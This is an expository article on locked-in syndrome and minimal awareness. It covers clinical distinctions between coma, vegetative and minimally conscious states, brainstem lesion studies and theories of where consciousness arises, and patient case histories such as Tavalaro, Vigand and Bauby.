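# Consciousness without language: what locked-in syndrome and brainstem stroke show about minimal awareness

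## Consciousness, language and movement: the distinctions the evidence depends on

Locked-in syndrome is a condition in which a person is awake and conscious but almost entirely paralysed. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem, the stalk of tissue that joins the brain to the spinal cord. According to Schiff (2026), in *Locked-In Syndrome*, patients can no longer move their limbs or lower face, chew, swallow, speak, or turn their eyes to the side. They can still hear, see, think, blink, and look up and down. The condition is rare, with roughly 0.7 to 1 new cases per million people a year in Western countries, according to Walusinski (2025), in *Le locked-in syndrome a-t-il été décrit par les romanciers...*. It interests people who study consciousness because it separates abilities that nearly always occur together: having experiences, understanding words, speaking and moving.

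*Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) opens with the words of Julia Tavalaro, a patient who woke from a coma and found she could "move nothing but my eyes". Suppose a patient in that condition has her eyes open, and so is awake, but does not squeeze a visitor's hand when asked or pull away from a pinch. Her lack of response shows very little, since a paralysed hand stays still whatever the patient feels.

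If the visitor asks the patient to look up twice, and the patient does so then and again on the next request, the visitor learns that the patient heard the sentence, understood it, remembered it long enough to act, and chose to comply. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the patient might be unconscious, deaf, drowsy, unable to understand words, or unable to move the eyes. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* (2019) notes that clinicians mistakenly think some locked-in patients are unconscious because their eyes and eyelids are also paralysed. Schiff recommends a simple test for every patient who cannot move, which is to ask them to blink or to look up and down.

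### Wakefulness, awareness and content

Medical usage divides consciousness into arousal and awareness (Hawkins 2026, *Can she hear me?*). Arousal is wakefulness, which shows in open eyes and a cycle of sleep and waking. Hawkins takes awareness to mean what philosophers call subjective experience, so a patient who feels, hears or thinks anything at all is aware. Dreamers have experience without being awake, but after a brain injury the worry is mostly that someone with open eyes may have no experience.

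The content of experience is also separate from whether someone is having experiences at all. Picolas (2020) quotes a textbook definition in *Is the “Minimally Conscious State” Patient Minimally Self-Aware?* that gives consciousness two components, "content and arousal". Clinicians check content by asking patients about themselves, the place and the time. A patient who gets the year wrong has muddled content, but nobody would doubt that this patient is having experiences.

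### Language, speech, communication and behaviour

Language is the ability to understand and form words and sentences. Speech is one way to express language, and it needs working muscles in the tongue, lips, throat and chest. Communication is any exchange of messages, whether by speaking, writing, gesturing or blinking. Behaviour includes every movement an observer can see, even the many that carry no message.

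Anarthria is the inability to articulate speech because of a loss of control over the muscles that produce it. The person can still form a sentence but cannot say it. Aphasia is the loss of language itself through brain damage. In global aphasia, the most severe form, a person can say and understand little. Locked-in patients typically have anarthria without aphasia. The two conditions can look alike at the bedside because both may leave a patient silent.

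As early as 1825, Walusinski recounts, the French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud wrote that the organs of speech can be paralysed on their own, and that several patients who had lost their speech could still express their ideas in writing or gesture. These patients are evidence that thought can survive the loss of speech. Because writing is a form of language, they don't support the much larger conclusion that thought can survive the loss of language.

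Communication can also fail when language is preserved. A patient who answers by looking up for "yes" and down for "no" has to understand the question, recall the code, and keep both in mind while producing the answer. Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier (2025) report in *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* that even people who have clearly regained consciousness after a head injury may find such questions difficult.

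### The clinical states

Coma, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and the minimally conscious state are the main disorders of consciousness. The table compares them with locked-in syndrome. Its definitions follow two 2026 papers, *Prognostic value of auditory evoked potentials in disorders of consciousness* and *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness*. Its description of typical behaviours in minimally conscious patients comes from *Reappearance of Command-Following Is Associated With the Recovery of Language* (2019).

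| State | Wakefulness | Awareness | Language | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | None; eyes stay closed | No sign | No sign | Reflexes only |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | Eyes open, sleep-wake cycles | No sign | No sign | Reflexes only |
| Minimally conscious state minus | Present | Small, fluctuating but reproducible signs | No evidence | Fixing the gaze, following an object with the eyes, reaching for a painful spot |
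| Minimally conscious state plus | Present | Small, fluctuating but reproducible signs | Some evidence | Following a command, saying an intelligible word, or trying to communicate |
| Locked-in syndrome | Present | Intact | Usually intact | Usually vertical eye movement and blinking |
| Total locked-in syndrome | Present | Intact, by definition | Usually intact, but no bedside test can show it | None |

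A patient has emerged from the minimally conscious state once they can communicate reliably or use objects properly. The list of signs used to diagnose the state is still growing. *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness* mentions two recent candidates: resisting when someone tries to open the patient's eyes, and ceasing to startle at a repeated noise.

Bryan Jennett and Fred Plum coined "vegetative state" in 1972, and in 1994 a task force defined it as "complete unawareness of the self and the environment". Examiners cannot observe complete unawareness, only the absence of purposeful responses. In *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* (2010), Laureys, Celesia and colleagues proposed that name for the state, and it describes only what examiners observe. The neighbouring diagnosis went from a name that describes behaviour, "minimally responsive", to one that makes a claim about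 experience, "minimally conscious". American neurologists established the newer name with their criteria of 2002, and *A diagnostic illusory?* (2014) draws attention to the change.

### From Noirtier to the five criteria

Novelists described locked-in syndrome, or something close to it, before neurologists did. In Alexandre Dumas's *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which began to appear in 1844, the old man Noirtier de Villefort is paralysed and mute after a stroke. He closes his eyes for "yes" and winks several times for "no", and Dumas calls him a corpse with living eyes. Teive, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *The locked-in syndrome*, treat him as a characteristic case and find a very similar one in Émile Zola's *Thérèse Raquin*, published about twenty years later. Walusinski is less convinced, because both characters sit in armchairs without special support and eat without difficulty, whereas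 a fully locked-in patient cannot hold the trunk upright or swallow. He suggests that Noirtier could be living with the after-effects of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammatory disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

The first medical report of what may have been locked-in syndrome dates from 1875, when Camille Darolles, a hospital intern, presented a case to the Société Anatomique in Paris. A previously healthy woman of 36 had a violent headache for six days, then lost consciousness for about a quarter of an hour. She came round with her right side paralysed and her speech slurred, and by the next day she could neither speak nor move her limbs. She tried to answer the doctors' questions by moving her eyes, and managed to tell them that her senses were intact and her head still hurt. She died within days. The autopsy showed a plug the size of a grape pip in the basilar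 artery, which supplies the brainstem.

Historians disagree about what this case establishes. Teive and colleagues, including Walusinski, called it the first description of the syndrome. Three years later, writing alone, Walusinski argued that the woman died too soon for anyone to document her state of consciousness, and that only the autopsy makes the diagnosis possible. That seems too strict, because Teive and colleagues quote Darolles's sentence about the eye movements, which describes a person trying to answer questions. Neurologists still use this kind of evidence.

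Fred Plum and Jerome Posner named locked-in syndrome in 1966, in *Diagnosis of Stupor and Coma*. They also called the patients "de-efferented", meaning cut off from the nerve pathways that carry commands out of the brain. The passage that Walusinski gives in French is largely about misdiagnosis. Sudden paralysis with loss of the voice can easily suggest coma or akinetic mutism, a state in which patients lie awake without moving or speaking and seem to have little or no mental life. Appropriate eye movements distinguish locked-in patients from both. Plum and Posner knew of some who had learned to signal in Morse code and could convey complex ideas.

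In 1979 Gerhard Bauer and colleagues divided locked-in syndrome by how much movement remains, and most later work follows them. As Gosseries and colleagues summarise the scheme, patients with the classic form keep only vertical eye movement and blinking, while those with the incomplete form also have some other voluntary movement. Patients with the total form cannot move even their eyes but are still conscious. A bedside examination cannot establish that they are conscious, and *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (2019) says that clinicians need electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The diagnosis then depends on how reliably clinicians can infer experience from brain waves. The word "complete" can also mislead in older papers. In a rival scheme of 2002, which Psychiatric Times describes,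 José León-Carrión and colleagues used it both for patients with no movement at all and for patients who could still move their eyes.

The American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine set out five criteria in 1995:

1. The eyes stay open. (The examiner should first rule out drooping lids.)
2. Basic cognitive abilities are intact.
3. The voice is absent or extremely weak.
4. All four limbs are paralysed or severely weak.
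5. The patient communicates mainly by moving the eyes or blinking.

The fifth criterion excludes anyone with the total form. It also requires patients to communicate, so someone with the same paralysis plus severe aphasia would have great trouble satisfying an examiner and might well receive a different diagnosis. Studies of locked-in patients therefore draw mostly on people whose language survived. These patients have language partly because brainstem strokes tend to spare it and partly because clinicians identify them by their ability to communicate.

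Locked-in syndrome is not a disorder of consciousness. Aubinet and colleagues exclude it because patients keep their awareness, cognition and ability to communicate, but lose the means of acting. Some researchers have used the term "functional locked-in syndrome" for patients who look unresponsive but whose brain activity suggests awareness. *What names for covert awareness?* (2022) records the objection that this term borrows the name of a condition that is not a disorder of consciousness. Patients who respond to commands with changes in brain activity but not with behaviour are now usually said to have cognitive motor dissociation.

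A stroke can cause both locked-in paralysis and severely impaired consciousness, as in the patients Schnetzer, Steinbacher and colleagues (2023) describe in *The vascular locked-in and locked-in-plus syndrome*. Finding the paralysis, or the damage that causes it, therefore does not by itself prove that the patient is aware.

### Two meanings of "minimal awareness"

"Minimal awareness" could mean that a patient has little experience, or that an examiner has little evidence of it. Picolas argues that clinical practice relies on counting signs, and classes a patient as minimally conscious if they show a minimum number of voluntary behaviours. A patient whose eyes follow a mirror on some days but not others meets that standard. The patient's experience could be faint and fragmented, or it could be rich but almost impossible for them to express.

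The division into "plus" and "minus" shows that a diagnosis need not reflect how much a patient experiences, even though the labels sound like a ranking of awareness. Aubinet and colleagues report that, at rest, "plus" patients had stronger connections in the left-sided language network than "minus" patients, but the groups did not differ significantly in networks that scientists associate with awareness of self and surroundings. The lack of a significant difference does not prove the groups equal, but it fits the plain reading of the criteria, on which "minus" means that nobody has found evidence of language.

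A patient who shows little evidence of consciousness could also have no experience at all. *Auditory Event-Related "Global Effect" Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* (2021) supports renaming the minimally conscious state a "cortically mediated state". Following an object with the eyes shows that a network in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is working. But much cortical processing happens without consciousness, and an examiner cannot tell from eye tracking alone whether the processing behind it is conscious. Hawkins argues that clinicians should presume consciousness in unresponsive patients, because treating a conscious person as unconscious is worse than the opposite mistake. That is a good reason to give pain relief, but it is not evidence about whether the patient feels pain.

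Philosophers use "minimal" in another sense, for a basic kind of experience. Dan Zahavi and others hold that every experience comes with a tacit sense of being the one who has it, even without self-reflection. Picolas asks whether brain-injured patients might have this bare self-awareness after losing the capacity to reflect. He also takes seriously the possibility that growing up with language and reflection changes human experience so thoroughly that someone who loses them through brain damage loses self-awareness altogether.

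His proposed test adapts a brain-scanning study in which eleven healthy volunteers counted red balls on a screen, either from their own viewpoint or from that of a figure in the scene. He would infer minimal self-awareness if patients showed the brain activity associated with taking one's own viewpoint. But the volunteers had to understand which viewpoint to take. Unless someone devises a version without instructions, the test would miss the patients who matter most to the question, those who no longer understand words.

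### Three claims to test

The evidence from paralysed and brain-injured patients bears on three claims:

1. Experience can exist without behaviour.
2. Experience can exist without speech.
3. Experience can exist without language.

Locked-in syndrome is almost enough by itself to show that consciousness does not require speech. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, could not speak after a brainstem stroke in 1995, but he dictated a memoir by blinking his left eyelid as an assistant recited the alphabet.

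Locked-in syndrome also bears directly on whether consciousness requires behaviour, although a patient who blinks is still behaving, if only just. The relevant evidence comes from patients who later described periods when they could give no signal, and from the total form of the syndrome. Gosseries and colleagues cite a parallel in surgical patients who received muscle relaxants with too little anaesthetic and lay awake and paralysed during an operation. Afterwards, these patients said the worst part was desperately wanting to move or speak and being unable to. Such reports miss any experience the patient doesn't remember, but one credible report is enough to show that experience without behaviour is possible.

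Locked-in syndrome provides only indirect evidence about whether experience requires language. Locked-in patients answer spoken questions by spelling out their replies, so we learn what they experience through language. Their cases weaken the argument from silence, which is one argument against experience without language, but do little more. The direct evidence has to come mainly from aphasia, and even aphasia can test only one version of the claim that experience is possible without language, since an adult who loses language has already spent a lifetime with it. This evidence is also hard to collect with the usual tools. Aubinet and colleagues cite a study in which the standard bedside scale classified half of the fully conscious patients with global aphasia as minimally conscious.

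## Lesion studies: which brainstem strokes spare consciousness and which abolish it

Whether a brainstem stroke leaves someone locked in or in a coma depends mostly on how far back the damage reaches. The brainstem consists, from top to bottom, of the midbrain, the pons and the medulla. The front of the pons is mostly nerve fibres, including those that run from the cortex down towards the muscles. The tegmentum, the rear part of the brainstem, holds the cell groups that keep the brain awake. The pons measures only two or three centimetres from front to back, so a stroke that reaches slightly further back can cause a coma instead of locked-in syndrome.

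### What a stroke in the front of the pons cuts

The basilar artery runs up the front surface of the pons. Short branches enter near the midline and feed the front of the pons on both sides. Longer branches wrap around its sides and reach much of the tegmentum, and arteries near the top of the basilar supply more of it. If a clot blocks the middle of the artery, the tissue fed by the short branches dies, but the tegmentum may survive on blood from the other vessels.

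The dying tissue contains the two corticospinal tracts, which carry commands for moving the arms, legs and trunk from the cortex to the spinal cord. A stroke in one half of the brain usually paralyses only the opposite side of the body because it damages one tract. The two tracts run close together in the pons, so a single clot can damage both.

The corticobulbar tracts run alongside the corticospinal tracts and carry commands for the face, jaw, tongue and throat. Without these, the patient cannot speak, chew or swallow at will. The cells that drive the muscles directly may be unharmed, so some patients still yawn or cough but cannot do either on purpose. *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome* (Maciejewicz, 2022) mistakenly lists aphasia among the features of the condition. Locked-in syndrome does not cause aphasia because the language areas are in the cortex, far above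 the stroke.

Turning the eyes to the side depends on the sixth cranial nerve. Its cell bodies sit towards the back of the lower pons, and its fibres run forward through the pons to its surface. Maciejewicz attributes the loss of sideways gaze to damage to both the cell bodies and the fibres. If so, a stroke can extend partway into the tegmentum without causing a lasting coma, provided the upper part is spared.

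The centre for looking up and down is in the midbrain, above the damage. Commands from the cortex can reach it without passing through the pons, and the nerves that move the eyes vertically also start in the midbrain. One of them, the third cranial nerve, also raises the upper eyelid. Squeezing the eye shut takes a different muscle, which depends on a nerve from the pons and is usually weak or paralysed. But the lid also falls when the lifting muscle relaxes, so a patient can blink by relaxing that muscle and then raising the lid again.

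Looking up and blinking survive because the pathways that control them lie above the stroke, not because they have a special connection with consciousness. Hearing and much of the sense of touch survive because their pathways run behind the motor fibres, so Plum and Posner's word "de-efferented" describes the result well.

If the stroke spares the cortex and the cells that keep it awake, the cortex should keep working, and scans of its energy use suggest that it does. Gosseries and colleagues describe positron emission tomography measurements of how fast brain tissue consumes glucose. No area of cortex had significantly lower metabolism in acutely locked-in patients than in healthy people of the same age. This result was preliminary, and normal glucose use is not the same as experience. But it does distinguish these patients from those with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, whose cortical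 metabolism is typically far below normal.

### When the damage spreads

Many strokes extend beyond the front of the pons. The motor fibres pass through the front of the midbrain before they reach the pons, so damage to that part of the midbrain can paralyse the whole body too. If the stroke also damages the third nerve on both sides, the lids droop and the patient can neither raise them nor look up. The patient then looks asleep or comatose, and their eyes may not move on request even when an examiner lifts the lids. This is why the 1995 criteria include a warning about drooping lids.

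A stroke can also extend backwards into the upper tegmentum, or upwards into the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain that gets some of its blood from arteries near the top of the basilar artery. Patients with this mixed damage, such as the "locked-in-plus" patients of Schnetzer and colleagues, are the hardest to assess because paralysis hides any awareness they keep or regain, and they might wake up over several weeks with no way to show it.

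According to Maciejewicz, many locked-in patients begin in a coma or a vegetative state and may come out of it without anyone knowing. Swelling or a temporary shortage of blood could stop the tegmentum working for a time without killing it. A scan some weeks later would then show damage only to the front of the pons. The scan would be a fair guide to whether the patient can be conscious now, but it would not show when the patient woke up.

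### The strokes that cause coma

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, looked for the part of the tegmentum where damage causes coma. They outlined the damage on MRI scans from 47 patients with brainstem strokes and transferred the outlines to detailed images of a donated brainstem. Later they sliced that brainstem and examined it under a microscope to work out which cell groups each stroke had probably hit.

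Nine of the patients were in a coma, and 38 were not. Among the 38, the damage lay outside the tegmentum in 29 and affected a very small part of it, on one side only, in the remaining nine. The comatose patients had much more extensive damage to the tegmentum, on both sides in seven of the nine. This damage was confined to the pons in four of the comatose patients and included both the upper pons and the midbrain in the other five.

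The comatose patients' lesions overlapped most in an area containing several small cell groups, including the parabrachial nucleus and the locus coeruleus, which supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline. Strokes do not follow the borders between cell groups, and this area also contains white matter, so the study cannot show whether coma results from the loss of particular cells or of fibres that pass between them. Four of the comatose patients developed a very high temperature without infection and died. Their lesions overlapped most in the core of the pontine tegmentum, which suggests that this region helps to regulate body temperature as well as wakefulness.

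Some of the nine could have been awake and totally locked in, because doctors diagnose coma from behaviour, and a large stroke in the upper brainstem can abolish the last movements a conscious patient has. Anatomy alone cannot rule this out for the five whose damage reached the midbrain. The four with damage in the pons alone are better evidence, because the centre for vertical gaze and the nerve to the eyelids should have been intact. Had they been awake, they should have been able to open their eyes and look up.

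Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not, and tested each point in the brainstem for an association with coma. They found that damage to a small region in the upper, rear part of the pons, slightly to the side of the midline, was associated with coma. Ten of the 12 coma-causing lesions involved this region. It lies in or near the inner part of the parabrachial nucleus, according to the review *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*.

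Fischer and colleagues then used scans of healthy people at rest to look for parts of the cortex whose activity rises and falls in step with this region's. They found two, one in the insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain, and one in the anterior cingulate, near the midline at the front. In patients with disorders of consciousness, these two areas were out of step with each other, more so than the areas within other brain networks. The scans cannot show whether the disconnection causes the loss of consciousness or merely accompanies it.

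Animal experiments count against the idea that damage to the tegmentum causes coma by depriving the brain of sensory input. *Coma and other disorders of consciousness*, an older textbook chapter, describes animals in which researchers cut the sensory pathways at the sides of the brainstem but left the central tegmentum intact. The animals did not become comatose and could still respond correctly to some signals they had learned. As an example of the loss of all motor output, the chapter describes patients with advanced tetanus, who can look comatose, though closer examination usually shows that they perceive normally.

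### Cortical wounds and the arousal network

People can also lose consciousness after an injury to the cortex that leaves the brainstem untouched. Snider, Hsu and colleagues studied 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam (*Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, 2020). Of these, 64 had stayed conscious, 91 had been unconscious for less than a day and 16 for longer. None of the wounds touched the rear of the brainstem.

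No single spot in the brain had a significant association with loss of consciousness. The team then looked at what each damaged area would normally be connected to. Using resting scans from 1,000 healthy people, they measured how closely activity in each damaged area usually tracks activity in the coma region that Fischer and colleagues had identified. This measure predicted who had lost consciousness. To the team's surprise, the relationship was negative. The wounds most associated with loss of consciousness were in areas that tend to be quiet when the brainstem region is active, and active when it is quiet.

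Snider and colleagues suggest that these areas of cortex normally restrain certain serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem. Without this restraint, the cells might suppress activity across the whole cortex. If so, the brainstem can shut the cortex down as well as keep it awake. The researchers offer this as a model to test, and much of their support for it comes from rodents.

This study is limited by how the army's doctors recorded unconsciousness. They counted men as unconscious if they appeared so and did not respond to spoken commands. Men with wounds to the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people, were more likely to be in that group, and some of them may have been conscious but dazed and unable to understand speech. Snider and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain everyone counted as unconscious lacked awareness. However, the link with the brainstem remained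 after the team adjusted for the wound's size and hemisphere, so aphasia is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The study also relied on CT scans taken 35 years after the injuries, and it included only men who had lived that long. It had no participants whose wounds had caused permanent unconsciousness.

Stroke and wound studies show where damage matters but not how the parts of the wakefulness system are connected. *Multimodal MRI reveals brainstem connections that sustain wakefulness in human consciousness* (Edlow, Olchanyi and colleagues, 2024) mapped these connections in three donated brains from people with no neurological disease. The researchers stained tissue sections to find the relevant cell groups, then traced the pathways between them with a form of MRI that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres. The network extends from the brainstem through the hypothalamus and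 thalamus to the basal forebrain, on the underside of the front of the brain. It also connects with the default mode network, a set of cortical areas that are most active at rest and that researchers associate with awareness.

The team then examined scans of 84 living volunteers, as Bertagnolli (2024) recounts in *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain*. The ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that produces dopamine, was a hub between the two networks. The researchers have since begun a trial of whether stimulating it can restore consciousness in people who are comatose after a head injury. According to PsyPost's *Mapping human consciousness*, the study was limited by its very small sample of three brains and by images too coarse to follow single nerve fibres.

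Damage to these pathways seems to be associated with coma in living patients. *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness* cites an earlier study by Snider that found about 20% fewer connections from the tegmentum to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain in comatose patients.

### Does experience arise in the brainstem?

When damage to the tegmentum causes coma, it shows that the region, or something that passes through it, is necessary for wakefulness. It does not show that the region produces experience, just as losing consciousness within seconds of the heart stopping does not show that the heart produces experience.

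According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, most researchers see the upper brainstem as an "enabling condition" for experience and think experience itself arises in the cortex, or in the cortex and thalamus together. The mechanism is plausible, since *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* explains that the cortex falls into slow, sleep-like rhythms when it loses its incoming connections and receives no stimulation. On this view, a stroke in the tegmentum causes unconsciousness because the cortex can no longer work normally.

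Brainstem damage may also have lasting effects on the cortex. *Morphological and electroencephalographic correlates in patients with disorders of consciousness* reports thinner cortex in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes of patients whose consciousness was impaired after a brainstem haemorrhage. Because a patient with a long-standing brainstem injury may have an abnormal cortex too, it is harder to attribute the symptoms to either region alone.

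In "Brainstem Theory of Consciousness" (*The Neuroscientist*, August 2026), the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron reject the standard account. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, they distinguish the things a person is aware of, such as sights, sounds and memories, from "raw sentience", the feeling of being there at all. They accept that the cortex supplies the sights and sounds, but argue that raw sentience comes from an ancient structure beneath it.

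Part of the disagreement may be about what needs explaining. Devor and Baron call raw sentience "phenomenal consciousness" and awareness of particular things "access consciousness". But Ned Block, the philosopher who introduced the terms, counted the way red looks as phenomenal and defined access by whether information is available for reasoning and report. A cortical theorist could grant that the brainstem supplies some bare feeling of existing, close to the minimal self-awareness Zahavi describes, and still hold that the experience of seeing red arises in the cortex.

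Devor and Baron's main evidence comes from pain. Starr (2026) explains in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* that surgeons who stimulate the cortex electrically can make patients see flashes or hear sounds but rarely cause pain, even when they stimulate areas that are active during it. Pain also has no dedicated area of cortex comparable to those for sight and hearing. Dolan describes a patient who still felt pain normally after extensive damage to the regions that most researchers consider responsible for it.

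These findings are good evidence against a single pain centre in the cortex, but weaker evidence for one in the brainstem. Pain could depend on a pattern of activity across many cortical areas, which an electrode in one place cannot reproduce and damage to a few areas does not abolish. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) offers a further argument, that the useful message in pain, fight or flee, is already available at the first relay in the central nervous system. But that message can be available, and even produce the right movement, without any pain, since a person with a severed spinal cord may pull a leg away from a pinch and feel nothing.

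In 2001, Devor's own laboratory added to the evidence by injecting minute amounts of anaesthetic into a small area of the brainstem in rats. The animals became as unresponsive as if they were under general anaesthesia. This result has the same ambiguity as a stroke, because the injection could have switched off a generator of experience or the support for a generator elsewhere, and the two would look identical from outside.

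To separate the two accounts, researchers would need a case in which one structure works without the other. An awake cortex with no tegmentum rarely if ever occurs naturally, because the stroke that destroys the tegmentum also puts the cortex into its sleep-like state. The reverse, a working tegmentum with little cortex, occurs in children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cerebral hemispheres. Some of them respond to familiar people, show preferences and seem to express pleasure and pain. Merker (2007) made these children central to an earlier argument that consciousness does not require a cortex. His definition suits the argument because it counts any feeling as conscious, however vague, provided someone experiences it.

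These children's behaviour cannot settle whether they experience anything. They smile and cry but cannot tell anyone what, if anything, they feel, whereas locked-in patients can spell out their feelings even though they can barely move. A defender of the cortex can argue that the brainstem produces the children's expressions without feelings, or that any feelings come from the remaining cortex. Both explanations are hard to test, and *Towards a comparative science of emotion* concludes that the evidence does not rule out some forms of consciousness in the upper brainstem, though it calls this a minority view.

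Devor and Baron can fairly point out that the cortical theories have problems too. A large 2025 study, which Dolan mentions, tested the two leading ones against each other and did not confirm key predictions of either. But that result doesn't confirm any prediction about the brainstem. In *Searching in the wrong place*, Devor, Baron and a colleague complained that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system integrates, does not explain how neurons produce first-person experience. Their own proposal, that the cortex feeds its results to a "still-enigmatic consciousness generator", doesn't explain this either.

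Locked-in syndrome cannot show which account is right, because the classic stroke spares both the cortex and the upper tegmentum. The two accounts differ much more over unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Many patients with that diagnosis have severe damage to the hemispheres but enough brainstem function to open their eyes each morning. If experience needs a working cortex, some of these patients probably feel nothing, but if Devor and Baron are right, some may be in pain.

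## Case histories: conscious patients who were taken for unconscious

Some patients whom doctors judged unconscious have later described lying there and hearing the doctors say so. These accounts are the most direct evidence that someone can have experiences while appearing to have none. How much they prove depends on whether the words are the patient's own, and on whether anything besides the patient's memory shows when the experiences happened.

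### Six years at Goldwater Memorial

Julia Tavalaro was 32 when bleeding around her brain put her in a coma in 1966. She woke in Goldwater Memorial Hospital in New York, almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. According to Kirkus Reviews (1997), the women who looked after her called her "the vegetable". According to Publishers Weekly's review of her memoir, *Look Up for Yes* (1997), some staff treated her cruelly and often caused her pain because they believed she could not feel it. In 1973 a speech therapist, Arlene Kraat, realised that Tavalaro could see, hear and understand. Tavalaro later wrote poetry, and eventually the memoir, with a machine that let her select letters.

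The sources disagree about when Tavalaro woke. Gosseries and colleagues say the coma lasted seven months, while she woke at least a year after her strokes according to Publishers Weekly and "soon after" them according to Kirkus Reviews. Tavalaro probably couldn't have settled the question, since people coming out of a coma seldom have a clear idea of the date. Kraat witnessed the end of her six years of unrecognised awareness, but it is uncertain when they began. No one can now establish whether she was aware throughout, but if she accurately remembered even one insult from a nurse in, say, 1970, she was conscious when she heard it.

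Richard Tayson, who taught her creative writing at the hospital, transcribed and edited her drafts. Kirkus Reviews found it hard to believe that many of the passages came from a high-school dropout who had rarely read more than a romance novel. This is a good reason to be cautious about the exact wording, especially where the book describes subtle feelings. There is still little reason here to doubt that she was conscious, because Kraat had established that she could understand what went on around her.

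A doctor can sometimes check a patient's memories against events that other people witnessed. In Discover's *Vital Signs*, a physician describes a nursing-home patient who turned out to be locked in and could answer questions by moving her tongue. She recalled several incidents in her room from earlier months, so the physician concluded that she had probably been aware for at least four months. She could have learned of some of these incidents later by overhearing the staff, but she would still have had to be conscious enough to follow their conversation. A few of the staff had thought that she sometimes responded to commands, but too rarely and inconsistently to convince anyone.

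Tavalaro could probably move her eyes for much of the time that the staff thought she was unconscious. If so, her case shows that a patient can be conscious without any behaviour that observers recognise as a sign of it. Like most of the famous cases, it does not show that a patient can be conscious without any behaviour at all.

### The blinks that Stéphane Vigand noticed

Philippe Vigand, a French publishing executive, was 32 when an artery supplying his brainstem tore in 1990. He spent two months in a coma. Gosseries and colleagues, citing the book he wrote with his wife Stéphane, report that his doctors at first considered him a "vegetable". Stéphane eventually realised that he was blinking in response to her comments and questions, but she had difficulty convincing the doctors.

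The doctors had some reason to be sceptical. People blink many times a minute without meaning to, so some blinks will follow a question by chance, and a hopeful wife may remember those and forget the rest. To settle the matter, someone had to ask for a response that was unlikely to occur by accident.

Philippe Van Eeckhout, a speech therapist, discovered more or less by luck that Vigand was conscious. While he was testing Vigand's gag reflex, Vigand bit his finger. Van Eeckhout shouted "chameau" (camel), and Vigand grinned. The grin was weak evidence of awareness, since brainstem damage can cause involuntary smiling and laughter. Van Eeckhout then asked him what two plus two made, and Vigand blinked four times. To do that, he had to understand the question, work out the sum and stop at the right number. Vigand later used a letter board to spell out his first phrase, "my feet hurt".

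*Only The Eyes Say Yes* is unusually useful as evidence because Philippe Vigand and his wife, Stéphane, each wrote one part. According to Bookshare's synopsis, Philippe heard "a gigantic explosion" in his head on the way to work, which only he could report. Stéphane saw him blinking herself, so her observations do not depend on his memory.

A newer case shows that a convincing test needs little equipment. Longreads' *Life with locked in syndrome* (2026) describes a patient called Bram, who heard his father pleading with doctors and realised that he had to make contact. He could only open his eyes. A doctor told him to open them when he heard the name of his own street, then read out several other street names before it. Bram opened his eyes at "American Road", where he lived. The other names served as a control, because if his eyes were opening at random, they could just as easily have opened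 at one of those.

Relatives spotted the first signs of awareness in other cases too. Kate Adamson's husband discovered in intensive care that she could answer questions by blinking, according to the Vanderbilt hospital's VUMC News (2023). The neurologist Steven Laureys, founder of a coma research group at Liège in Belgium, explains in Scientific American's *How Can We Tell If a Comatose Patient Is Conscious?* that families may notice slight movements or changes of expression that physicians miss. Families also spend far longer at the bedside, which matters when a patient can move only some of the time.

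Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *Locked-in syndrome: A qualitative study of a life story*, interviewed a Spanish couple who had been through a similar dispute. The husband had a stroke in 1999, three months after their wedding. His doctors knew he was conscious, but told the couple he would only ever move his eyes. His wife saw other small movements and was sure they were deliberate. The doctor thought they were spasms, because the husband did not move when asked. The husband remembers trying and failing to move when asked, which he found deeply frustrating. His wife persisted, and the doctors eventually changed the diagnosis from classic to incomplete locked-in syndrome. His case shows that a conscious patient can fail to move on request, so this failure is poor evidence that a silent patient is unconscious.

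On HEXI, a health website at the University of Oxford, the rehabilitation specialist Derick Wade says that anyone who has seen a locked-in patient will never confuse the condition with a vegetative state. He says such patients respond quickly and consistently, looking to one side or blinking as soon as someone asks. He is probably right when the patient is alert and has reliable eye movements, and the examiner thinks to test them. But Vigand's doctors seem not to have asked the right question, and the nursing-home patient described in Discover responded only occasionally.

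### Bauby and the authorship of a dictated book

Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor, had a stroke at 43 and emerged from a coma several weeks later. He dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking his left eyelid as his assistant, whom MedLink identifies as Claude Mendibil, recited the alphabet with the most common letters first. According to Gosseries and colleagues, he composed each passage in his head before he dictated it.

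A helper can influence a book written like this, because the helper may guess the rest of a word or sentence to save time and leave the patient to accept or reject the guess. Over a whole book, a tired author might let some imperfect guesses through. But Bauby moved his own eyelid and Mendibil did not have to touch him, so a second person could have written down the letters at which he blinked and compared them with hers.

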